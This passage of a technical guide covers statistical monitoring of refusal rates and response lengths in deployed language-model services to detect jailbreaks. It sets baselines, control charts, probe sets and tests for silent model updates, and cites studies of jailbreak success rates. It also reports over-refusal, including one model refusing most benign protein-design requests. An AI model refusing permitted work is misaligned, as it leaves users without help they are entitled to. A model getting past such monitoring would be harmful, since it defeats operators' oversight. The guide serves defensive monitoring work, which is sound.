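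Two large studies measured refusal rates on prompts from real users. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 13 open models, including the company's own, Beam. The company took 100,000 prompts from WildChat, using only English conversations with a single exchange and excluding duplicates and very long prompts. A judge model then labelled the responses. The refusal rate ranged from 1.7% for two DeepSeek models to 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, and Beam's was 2.3%.

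These figures leave out pivots, in which the model helps with something other than what the user asked for. Pivots made up another 0.5% to 1.3% of responses. GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3 both refused 2.2% of the prompts, but GLM-5.2 pivoted on 0.6% and GLM-5.3 on 1.2%. An operator that counts pivots as refusals would therefore record a rise from 2.8% to 3.4% instead of no change.

The second set of figures comes from Kireyev, who studied whether refusals drive users away. Chance partly decides which of two nearly identical prompts a model refuses, so comparing what the users did next works as a natural experiment. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with enough data, a refusal clearly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

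To make this comparison, Kireyev labeled refusals in 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. Some came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a 2023 demonstration site where people tried out different models. The rest came from two samples of WildChat, one of general traffic and one of only conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, a low cutoff that excludes clearly harmless prompts. The table gives the share of responses that were refusals for 14 of the models.

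| Model | LMSYS | WildChat, general | WildChat, risky only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 21.8% | – | – |
| Claude Instant 1 | 13.2% | – | – |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | 11.8% | – | – |
| Koala-13b | 10.1% | – | – |
| Vicuna-13b | 9.5% | – | – |
| Vicuna-33b | 6.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (version not recorded) | 8.0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | – | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | – | 4.2% | 10.4% |
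| GPT-4o mini | – | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | – | 1.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | – | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | – | – | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | – | – | 9.3% |

Other operators can't use either set of figures as a baseline. The same version of GPT-4.1 mini refused 1.9% of the time in one sample and 14.1% of the time in the other, even though 82% of the conversations in the general sample also scored above 0.01. An operator's customers, system prompt and filters could easily change the refusal rate by as much. WildChat's users also chose a free research chatbot, and many were enthusiasts or testers.

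A baseline measured with one judge model doesn't transfer to another either. Kireyev used GPT-5.4-mini as the main judge and substituted WildGuard where OpenAI's content filter rejected the judge's request. The two agreed on 89% of the first responses that both labelled. But among the 7,348 riskier conversations in GPT-4o mini's general sample, there were 978 refusals (13.3%) by Kireyev's main labels and 339 (4.6%) by WildGuard's.

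Published rates are still useful for catching large measurement errors. If the operator of a general English-language assistant measures a refusal rate of 0.1% or 30%, it should check its labeller before setting any limits.

### Segments and the reference period

An operator should split its traffic wherever the normal level differs, usually by model version, product, language and topic. Each split leaves fewer requests per segment and adds another chart that can raise an alarm by chance. Two languages can share a segment if they have the same refusal rate and the labeller is equally accurate in both.

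The reference period should cover whole weeks in which the model, the system prompt, the labeller and the token limit stayed the same. Four weeks give 28 daily values, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 14%.

Nobody can prove that a baseline period was free of attacks, but the operator can look for them by reading a sample of the answers on sensitive topics and the records of the accounts with the most refusals. The operator can also leave out any days with a known incident. If a jailbreak worked throughout the period and nobody noticed, the baseline includes it, and the chart can only show whether the problem has grown.

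A few bad days can also make the limits too wide. Suppose the daily refusal rate normally has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but failed attacks raised the rate by a full point on three of the 28 days. The standard deviation for the whole period would be about 0.34 points, more than twice the normal value. The operator can avoid most of this distortion by using the median as the level and calculating the spread from each day's distance to that median. The median of those distances, multiplied by 1.48, gives the standard deviation if the values follow a normal curve.

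### The window

For a proportion such as the refusal rate, the standard error comes from the binomial formula,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the normal refusal rate and n is the number of requests in the window. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 requests a day, a jailbreak lowered the refusal rate from 2.44% by 0.25 points. If the window contains 10,000 requests, the standard error is 0.154 points and the fall is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 requests, the standard error is 0.049 points and the fall is 5.1 standard errors.

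*Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a chapter of a statistics manual, gives two ways to set the limits. The first places them a fixed number of standard errors above and below the normal level. The default is three, and the results are called three-sigma limits. With these limits, the window needs about 34,000 requests for a fall of 0.25 percentage points to reach the lower limit. Even then, the measured rate would stay above the limit about half the time by chance.

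Three-sigma limits work badly in small windows. With fewer than about 360 requests, three standard errors below 2.44% is less than zero, so even a window with no refusals wouldn't raise an alarm. The lower limit is useful only if n, the number of requests in the window, is greater than 9(1 − p) ÷ p, where p is the baseline refusal rate.

The upper limit, by contrast, produces too many false alarms in small windows. In a window of 200 requests, the limit is 5.7%, so 12 refusals cross it. Chance alone produces 12 or more refusals about 0.4% of the time, three times as often as a normal curve would suggest. For small segments, the operator should use the manual's second method, which starts from an acceptable probability of a false alarm and finds the matching number of refusals.

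A longer window reduces chance variation, but it delays the alarm and dilutes the effect of short attacks. A two-hour attack affects only a twelfth of a day's traffic if requests arrive evenly. An operator with enough traffic can check an hourly window for large changes and a daily one for small changes.

### Repeated users

The binomial formula assumes that requests are independent, but people who are refused often try again. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations in Kireyev's risky sample, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Empty messages, which made the model respond again, were 41% of all messages that followed a refusal.

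If refusals arrive in groups of the same size, the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the group size. It triples if they arrive nine at a time from the same account. The fall of 0.25 percentage points on 100,000 requests is then 1.7 standard errors instead of 5.1, and no longer stands out from chance variation.

Kireyev's results show how much repeated users can matter. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, where 76% of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once, allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large. For GPT-4o's risky sample, where 34% did, the confidence interval widened by only about a fifth. These are errors in the estimated effect of a refusal on whether users continue. They aren't errors in the refusal rate, so an operator can't borrow either factor and has to calculate its own:

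standard error = √(sum over accounts of (refusals − p × requests)²) ÷ total requests

For example, an account with 40 requests and 10 refusals contributes (10 − 0.98)², or about 81, to the sum. An independent request contributes about 0.024 on average, so this one account adds as much variation as 3,400 independent requests. The operator can also chart the share of accounts that had at least one refusal instead, which counts each persistent user only once.

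The operator should also compare the calculated standard error with how much the rate varied from day to day in the reference period, and use the larger figure. On a service with a million requests a day, the binomial standard error is only 0.015 percentage points, so a slight change in what customers ask about could push the rate past the limits every day.

### Daily and weekly cycles

Some of the variation is predictable, such as the daily cycle in response length that Xiang and colleagues found. Refusal rates probably have cycles too, because people ask for different things at work and at home. An operator that compares every hour's figures with a single average will either get false alarms at the same time each day or need limits so wide that they hide real changes.

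The simplest remedy is to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, such as Tuesday at 3 p.m. with previous Tuesdays at 3 p.m. But eight weeks of data give only eight values for each hour of the week, and a standard deviation calculated from eight values can easily be 25% too high or too low.

An operator with less history can estimate one adjustment for each hour of the day and one for each day of the week, for 31 estimates instead of 168. The operator then subtracts both adjustments from every reading and calculates a single spread from what remains. This method assumes that Saturdays follow the same hourly pattern as Mondays, which the operator can check on a chart. Public holidays and school terms need separate treatment because they fall outside the weekly pattern.

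### Response length

A few very long responses can greatly raise the average length, even when every response answers the same prompt. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* collected repeated responses to the same prompts. The 99th-percentile length for the average prompt was almost 11 times the median, and the longest tenth of the responses contained 36% of the tokens.

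The paper fitted several standard distributions to these lengths. The log-t distribution passed a test of fit for 93% of the prompts, compared with 60% for the better-known log-normal and 11% for the exponential. The exponential may still describe the lengths of all responses on a service combined, as Xiang and colleagues found. A log-t distribution has such a heavy tail that its average would be infinite without a token limit, so the plain average an operator charts depends partly on where that limit is set.

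The operator can instead chart the average logarithm of response length. On this scale, a change from 100 to 200 tokens counts as much as a change from 1,000 to 2,000. One enormous response has little effect on the average, so the chart is steadier but less sensitive to an attack that produces only a handful of them.

To detect that kind of attack, the operator can find the 99th percentile of response length in the reference period and count how many later responses exceed it. In a window of 10,000 responses, the expected count is about 100, with a standard error of about 10, so the three-sigma limits are 70 and 130. Because the share of responses above the percentile is a proportion, the operator can use the same formulas as for refusals, including the correction for repeated users.

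Responses that reach the token limit need a separate count, because the log doesn't show how long they would have been. If more than 1% of responses reach the limit, the 99th percentile is the limit itself, and no response can exceed it. Changing the limit also changes the average. If response lengths without a limit would follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 tokens, raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 would increase the logged average from about 432 tokens to 491, or 14%, without any change in what users asked for.

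It is better to compare a response's length with the length its prompt would normally produce. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, generated 16 responses to each prompt and trained software to predict the median length. They tested it on mathematics, coding, long texts and chat, using two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table compares the software's average error, in tokens, with the error from guessing the same length every time. The last row shows how far single responses typically fell from the median for their prompt.

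| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every prompt | 132 | 95 |
| Best prediction from the prompt | 57 | 44 |
| Random variation between responses | 43 | 37 |

Reading the prompt cuts the error by more than half, but no predictor can remove the variation in the last row. The operator of a rented model can't use this method because it needs access to the model's internal calculations, but the scheduling paper's predictor needs only the text of the prompt. It accounted for 82% of the variation between prompts in typical length, on a log scale, and 76% of the variation in spread. Protect AI built a simpler predictor that sorts prompts into broad length bands. It scored about 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, though its estimates of exact word counts became unreliable for longer responses.

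With a predicted level and spread for each prompt, the operator can express every response as a deviation:

deviation = (ln(actual length) − predicted log length) ÷ predicted log spread

For a prompt with a typical length of 200 tokens and a log spread of 0.5, a response of 1,000 tokens has a deviation of 3.2. On a normal curve, only about 1 response in 1,600 would be that long. With the log-t distribution used in the scheduling paper, about 1 in 50 would be. A response five times the typical length is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the operator should chart the average deviation for a segment or an account.

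Like Failure-First's comparison with the typical refusal, this method works best on prompts that the model nearly always refuses briefly. It misses harmful requests disguised as ordinary essay questions, because the predictor will forecast an essay-length response.

### Fixed limits, moving averages and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measurement over time with limits that show when to investigate. The simplest kind compares each new reading with fixed three-sigma limits and ignores all earlier readings. It is good at catching large, sudden changes, but SPC for Excel's *Keeping the Process on Target* explains that it isn't necessarily the best chart for small ones. Readings that are all slightly low would never cross the limit, although together they may be strong evidence of a change.

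An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines each new reading with the earlier ones:

new average = λ × new reading + (1 − λ) × old average

The average starts at the baseline. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a low value makes older readings count for more. SigmaXL, a statistics program, uses a default weight of 0.1 and sets the limits 2.7 standard deviations of the average from the baseline. The average varies less by chance than single readings do, so these limits eventually settle at only 0.62 of a single reading's standard error from the baseline.

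A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the deviations themselves. To detect a fall, the operator calculates

new sum = max(0, old sum + (baseline − new reading) ÷ standard error − k)

and investigates when the sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops small deviations from accumulating, and the sum never goes below zero, so a long normal period doesn't delay a later alarm. SigmaXL's defaults are k = 0.5 and h = 5, which suit a shift of one standard error. A second sum with the sign reversed detects rises.

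Suppose a service has a normal refusal rate of 2.44%, with a standard error of 0.15 points after correcting for repeated users. A jailbreak starts working on day 3 and lowers the rate by about 0.25 points. The EWMA chart has run long enough for its limits to settle, and its value is at the baseline before day 1. The readings below are invented.

| Day | Refusal rate | Fall in standard errors | EWMA | CUSUM |
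|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47% | −0.2 | 2.443% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.41% | 0.2 | 2.440% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.17% | 1.8 | 2.413% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.26% | 1.2 | 2.397% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.14% | 2.0 | 2.372% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.20% | 1.6 | 2.355% | 4.6 |
| 7 | 2.17% | 1.8 | 2.336% | 5.9 |

The fixed lower limit is 1.99%, and no reading comes near it. On day 7, the EWMA falls below its limit of 2.347% and the CUSUM passes its threshold of h = 5. With h = 4, the CUSUM would have raised an alarm on day 6, but a lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

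Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real change. The following figures are for charts that detect only a fall, and they assume independent, normally distributed readings.

| Size of the fall | Fixed three-sigma limit | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | 741 readings | about 930 |
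| 1 standard error | 44 | about 10 |
| 1.7 standard errors | 10 | about 5 |
| 4 standard errors | 1.2 | about 2 |

The CUSUM detects a small, lasting fall much sooner than the fixed limit and raises fewer false alarms. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends it for gradual drift. The fixed limit detects a very large fall sooner, so an operator can use fixed limits on hourly data and a CUSUM on daily data.

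*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM to detect when a deployed model has moved away from its tested version. It cites a proof that no method with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift faster. The proof applies exactly only if the sum uses the relative probability of each reading before and after the shift. According to the paper, a CUSUM that uses ordinary deviations, like those in the table, should still be nearly optimal.

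### How many false alarms to expect

A normally distributed reading falls outside two-sided three-sigma limits 0.27% of the time by chance. An operator that checks one metric for 50 segments every hour runs 1,200 tests a day and should expect about three false alarms in that time. If it checks both refusal rate and response length, it should expect between six and seven.

An operator does better to start from the number of alerts that staff can investigate. If staff can handle two false alarms a week and the operator runs 2,400 tests a day, each test can have a false-alarm probability of only about 0.012%, which requires limits at about 3.85 standard errors. In an hourly segment with 2,000 independent requests and a normal refusal rate of 2.44%, the rate would have to fall to about 1.1% to raise an alarm, compared with 1.4% under three-sigma limits.

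Checking less often also reduces false alarms. A daily test of one signal in each of the 50 segments would produce about one false alarm a week at three-sigma limits. Fifty daily CUSUMs that detect only falls would produce one about every 19 days. The operator could then keep hourly checks for the few segments where a delay would matter most.

False alarms come in clusters, because one cause can affect many segments at once. An average of three a day may mean several days with none and then 20 in an hour. The operator should group alarms that begin together and investigate them as one event.

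### Replaying past data

The published run lengths rely on assumptions that real traffic violates. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, run lengths for EWMA charts usually assume that the data are independent and normally distributed. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies a related chart to text as a model generates it, states that its formal guarantee against false alarms may fail because successive readings depend on one another. Refusal rates have the same problem if a user's retries continue from one hour into the next.

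The operator should run the alert rule on past data that it didn't use to set the baseline. Over 90 days, 1,200 tests a day at three-sigma limits should produce about 290 alarms. If this run produces 900, the true spread is larger than the estimate, or the data contain cycles or incidents that the baseline missed. Reading the exchanges behind a sample of these alarms should show which explanation is right, if the operator still has the text.

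Replay also shows why an operator shouldn't copy somebody else's threshold. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a CUSUM to detect when a small model's reasoning is going wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, a threshold of 11.4 raised an alarm in 3 of 62 healthy runs, or 4.8%. On another set, the threshold had to be 47.7 to give almost the same rate, 14 of 299, or 4.7%. An estimate from a short replay with few alarms is also uncertain, as 3 alarms in 62 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

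A replay without attacks measures only false alarms. To estimate how quickly the rule would detect a jailbreak, the operator can copy the logs, choose a start date, relabel 250 refusals a day as answers from then on, and count the days until an alarm. It can repeat this with different start dates and numbers of relabelled refusals, and replace the lengths of the relabelled responses with those of real answers. This tests the rule's arithmetic but not the labeller, which might mistake some real jailbroken answers for refusals.

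### When the baseline absorbs an attack

An operator also has to decide whether to update the baseline over time. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) gives the options of comparing a model's responses in each period with those from the previous period or with the original baseline. The first option adapts to harmless changes, but it can also adapt to an attack.

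Suppose a segment for sensitive topics has 500 requests a day and a refusal rate of 90%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. A jailbreak spreads slowly and lowers the rate by 0.1 points a day. If the baseline is the average of the previous seven days, each day's rate is expected to be only 0.4 points below it, less than a third of a standard error. The chart will probably look normal for months. But after 60 days, the rate is 6 points below the original baseline, or about 4.5 standard errors.

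A fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated. In Kireyev's data, the refusal rate of the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% that month to 25.4% in March 2024. Knowing the date as well as the prompt barely improved predictions of whether the model would refuse, which suggests that users had started asking for different things. By March, an operator still using November's limits would have had an alert every day.

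The safest approach is to keep both comparisons and update the fixed baseline only after someone has looked at why the rate moved. The operator can do this every quarter, for example, and after any model update. The new baseline should leave out windows with an unresolved alert, and the operator should keep every old baseline. If each quarterly update accepts a two-point fall in the refusal rate on a sensitive topic, the rate will have fallen 16 points after two years, and only a comparison with the first baseline will show the full drop.

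## False alarms from model updates and traffic changes

A baseline describes one system receiving one mix of requests. If the provider updates the model or customers start asking for different things, the refusal rate and response length can both cross their alert thresholds without an attack. An operator who gets an alert therefore has to find out whether the system, the traffic, or both changed.

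### How much an update can change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, responded to the same questions. These included 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly, each asked both plainly and inside a well-known jailbreak prompt. The table shows how many got a direct answer.

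| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's responses to the sensitive questions also shrank from over 600 characters to about 140. It answered fewer of them, and its refusals became shorter. In one example, the March version explained its refusal in a paragraph, while the June version apologised in a single sentence.

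An operator who switched from the March version of the model to the June version would have seen refusals rise and responses get shorter, the opposite of what security guides expect from a jailbreak. But some operators had a good reason to switch back. Over half of the March version's answers to a set of programming problems ran as delivered, compared with 10% of the June version's, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Switching back would have looked like an attack, because it would have raised direct answers to sensitive questions from 5% to 21% and made the responses more than four times as long.

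A single update can also lengthen some responses and shorten others. GPT-4's average answer to a question about prime numbers fell from 638 characters to 4, while the code it wrote became 20% longer. An update's effect on a service's average response length therefore depends on what its customers ask for.

More recent updates have had equally uneven effects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. A third of the prompts were benign, meaning they concerned human proteins with no biosecurity warnings. Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the benign requests and Opus 4.6 refused 33.3%, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

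A technical fault can look like a change in refusals. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) compares two OpenAI audio models, because OpenAI replaced one with the other in May 2026 while the researchers were collecting data. The old model refused 81% of requests to estimate a speaker's age. The new one responded to 34.5%, so its refusal rate was at most 65.5%, but none of those responses gave an age, and each asked for the recording that the researchers had already sent. The researchers couldn't rule out that the audio had never reached the model. An operator who saw only the fall in refusals might have suspected a jailbreak.

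Replacing one company's model with another's can change response length even more. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) sent the same 100 prompts to six models and got totals ranging from about 77,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B to 236,000 for GPT-5.1. A new model may also split text into tokens differently, which changes the token count even if the text is equally long. Recording character counts as well makes this easy to spot.

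### Safe completions

A change in training can reduce refusals and lengthen responses, the two supposed signs of a jailbreak. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5, replaces some refusals with partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to judge the user's intent from the prompt, then either comply fully or refuse. In their example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics when the wording was neutral but refused in one sentence when the wording sounded suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

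Safe-completion training concentrates on whether the response is safe. The model first learns from examples to choose between three kinds of response:

- It answers directly if the request is harmless.
- It gives general guidance without operational details if the content is restricted but not forbidden.
- It refuses, with a brief reason and some alternatives, if it can't safely help even in part.

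The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces responses and training favours those with a high reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare "I can't help with that" gets little because it scores low on helpfulness. A response can raise its helpfulness score by doing the task or offering useful alternatives, so the training favours longer replies over one-line refusals.

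Yuan and colleagues tested this by training two otherwise similar models, one with the old method and one with the new. On malicious prompts, the new method raised average helpfulness by more than one point on a four-point scale, while safety stayed about the same. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, so the new method presumably replaced many bare refusals with more useful responses.

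Suppose that a service receives 500 requests a day on sensitive topics and moves to a model with this training. The figures are invented.

| Response | Old model: share | Old model: tokens | New model: share | New model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 20 | 60% | 150 |
| Partial answer | 0% | – | 30% | 350 |
| Full answer | 10% | 900 | 10% | 900 |

The refusal rate falls from 90% to 60%, and the mean length rises from 108 tokens to 285. A jailbreak could cause the same changes, but here the number of full answers stays at 50 a day. Counting full and partial answers separately therefore distinguishes this case from a jailbreak much better than the refusal rate does. Someone should still read a sample of the partial answers, since the model may sometimes include too much detail.

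The training can also raise the refusal rate. GPT-5 declined the neutrally worded pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, then offered several paragraphs of safer help. The measured change also depends on the labeller. GPT-5's response opens with "Sorry", so a phrase list would count it as a refusal, and Jordan's results for GPT-5 mini showed that such lists can badly overcount refusals.

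Other developers may do the same. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain their refusals and suggest alternatives. Its own method is meant to make refusals more informative without changing which requests the model refuses. An update like this would lengthen responses without changing the refusal rate.

### Prompts, filters and settings

An operator can cause a false alarm by editing the system prompt. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their questions. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of three models from other companies varied by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. Those three models refused fewer than 1% of questions in the main test, which used the study's standard prompt. The questions were all about protein design, so a shop or a bank might see much smaller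 effects. Even so, a minor edit needs its own log entry.

Changing a filter can also affect both signals. If the provider loosens a filter that cuts responses off partway through, blocks fall and responses get longer. The operator can recognise this by counting blocks and written refusals separately. Moving the same model to another host can have a similar effect. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filtering by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

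Raising the token limit lengthens responses that used to stop at the old limit. A higher reasoning setting can make responses seem longer if the log counts hidden and visible tokens together. It can also produce more empty responses if hidden and visible tokens share one limit.

### Changes behind the same name

Providers don't always announce model changes. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but providers may also offer an alias, a general name they can redirect to a newer version. Only two publish which versions their aliases currently stand for. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

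Even a dated model name in a response doesn't prove that the system is unchanged, because the name is the provider's own claim. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders check this claim against the model, system prompt and filters actually in use. Only two of the nine providers flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often providers make changes without telling anyone.

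*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. Every hour for more than four months, its researchers requested a single token from each of 189 live services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. They concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. They had no independent record of real changes, so they counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above the running average. Many of these changes may have had no effect on refusals or response length.

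A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares October 2025 tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API with another team's results from August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the positive behaviour was about ten times as common. Differences in method probably don't explain the change, because GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both months.

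### Version tags and staged rollouts

The simplest protection is to tag every record with everything that could affect the response or its refusal label: the model the operator requested, the model that answered, the host, and the versions of the system prompt, filter settings, token limit, reasoning setting and refusal labeller. If the refusal rate drops at 2 p.m., just as a new system prompt goes live, the prompt is a likely cause. But an attack could have begun at the same time, so the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

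A staged rollout gives better evidence. The operator randomly assigns, say, 10% of accounts to the new version and leaves the others on the old one. Both groups send their requests over the same days, so differences in traffic should be small. If the refusal rate falls only in the new group, the update is probably responsible. If it falls in both, something other than the update is affecting it.

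With 100,000 independent requests a day and a normal refusal rate of 3.3%, the difference between a group of 10,000 requests and a group of 90,000 has a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points. A fall of 0.6 points would stand out after one day. The real standard error will be larger, because some people retry after a refusal. The operator should still assign whole accounts to a version, or a customer might get a refusal from one version and an answer from the other by asking twice.

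A fall in the new group's refusal rate could also come from a jailbreak that works only on the new version. To check, the operator can send the old version requests that the new version answered. If the old version refuses many of them, someone should read the new version's answers.

### Probe sets

An operator cannot stage a rollout if the provider changes the model without notice or has already retired the old version. The operator can instead send a probe set, which is a fixed list of test prompts, to the live system at regular intervals and before and after each planned change. Because the prompts stay the same, a different result suggests a change in the system rather than in user traffic.

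A useful set of prompts includes ordinary requests, harmless requests on sensitive topics, and requests that the system should refuse, in each major language. Prompts that the model refuses only some of the time are especially useful because small changes affect their results. The set should also include a few known jailbreaks, because plain questions may be a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered slightly more plain sensitive questions in June but slightly fewer with the jailbreak, though the differences were only six and four questions out of 100 and could be chance.

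The operator needs to run each test prompt several times. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes tests in which chatbots were asked to score pseudo-scientific claims. GPT-5.1 Chat refused one request in 6 of 20 runs and later in 3 of 20, with the same model version and randomness set to zero. A difference of that size could easily be chance. The paper also reports that a model refused in all fifteen runs on its website but never through the API, so the operator has to test each interface its customers use.

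*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of changing models and finds that none states how small a change it could have detected. An operator can estimate this for its own probe set:

standard error = √(sum over prompts of p(1 − p) ÷ k) ÷ N

Here p is a prompt's chance of refusal, k is the number of repeats, and N is the number of prompts. Suppose a set has 200 prompts, of which 160 always get the same result and 40 are refused half the time. With five repeats, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for the refusal rate and 1 point for the difference between two runs, so the set can reliably detect a change of about 3 points. Running the set twice on a day when nothing has changed is a good check on this estimate. Chen and colleagues did the same with opinion questions and found that two runs of GPT-3.5 gave different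 answers to 2.8% of them in March and 7.0% in June. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed.

The operator should also count how many results changed in each direction. Weidener and colleagues found that from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, three answers became refusals and three refusals became answers. From 4.6 to 4.7, 112 answers became refusals and only one refusal became an answer, which leaves little doubt that the system had changed.

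If the live refusal rate falls while the probe results stay the same, the traffic has probably changed. This doesn't rule out a jailbreak, because users who discover a jailbreak send different prompts without changing the system. A change in the probe results isn't always harmless either, since an intruder may have edited the system prompt. The operator can narrow down the cause by sending the probes both through the finished product and directly to the model. If only the product's results change, the cause is probably its system prompt or one of its own filters.

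The operator should tag probes separately so that it can leave them out of the live figures. It should also check the provider's terms, because six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined restrict benchmarking or competitive use.

### Tests for a changed model

Researchers have also developed tests that look for any change in a model, including changes a small probe set would miss. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, treat the service as a black box, meaning that the tester sees only its responses. The test has four steps:

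1. Send 100 everyday prompts to the service and collect one response to each.
2. Generate 100 responses to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score every response by how expected its words are according to the trusted copy, and find where the service's response ranks among the 100 others.
4. Check whether the ranks are spread evenly. If the two models are the same, the service's response is equally likely to land anywhere in the order.

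Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that send only some requests to a different model. They measured how often the test detected the change as that share rose from 0% to 100%, then averaged the detection rates. A perfect test would score close to 1, while one that flagged a change no more often than its permitted 5% false alarm rate would score about 0.05.

| Hidden change | Average detection |
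|---|---|
| Jailbreak instructions in the system prompt | 0.86–0.90 |
| Compression of the model to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 |
| Compression of the model to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 |

Quantization saves money by storing a model's numbers less precisely. The test was no better than chance at detecting 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. It was much better at detecting hidden jailbreak instructions, which matter more to an operator worried about attacks.

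The test requires a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for models whose weights are public. An operator that uses Claude or GPT through an API can't run it. Zhu and colleagues also used everyday prompts and cut responses off at 30 tokens, so their version could miss an update that affects only dangerous requests or makes long answers longer.

Some tests flag trivial differences. An older method that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison flagged one company's Mistral service every time, because the service left out the space at the start of each response. Their own test rarely flagged that service, but it flagged Llama on two commercial services in more than 95% of trials. This shows that the responses differed from those of the trusted copy, but it doesn't identify the cause.

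Other methods compare a service with its own past behavior, so they need no trusted copy. The single-token check in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, and was the most accurate of the three, with an AUC of 0.915. It works only if the provider reveals token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the output text. It searches for prompts whose outputs are especially sensitive to small changes in the model, then monitors those outputs. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method with the same limited access.

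Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose recognising a model from how often it uses common and rare words. A few thousand tokens were enough to separate the six models they tested, so the method might work on ordinary responses. But a change in what customers ask about would also change the vocabulary, and the study did not compare successive versions of the same model.

These tests help find silent updates, but the operator still needs the probe set to learn whether an update affected refusals or response length.

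### When the traffic mix changes

A service's overall refusal rate can fall even if the rate for each part of the service stays the same. For example, if a company offers a chat assistant and a coding assistant that refuses less often, the overall rate falls as the coding assistant receives a larger share of requests.

| | Chat | Coding | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests before | 80% | 20% | 100% |
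| Share of requests after | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Refusal rate | 4% | 0.5% | 3.3% before, 2.25% after |
| Mean length in tokens | 400 | 1,200 | 560 before, 800 after |

Refusals have fallen by almost a third and responses are 43% longer, although neither assistant has changed. One harmless cause moved both signals, so they aren't independent evidence, and their agreement doesn't confirm an attack. Many operators would still take this as strong evidence of a jailbreak, because both signals moved in the expected direction.

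A simple decomposition separates the effect of the mix from changes within each segment:

ΔR = Σ(w₁ − w₀)r₀ + Σw₁(r₁ − r₀)

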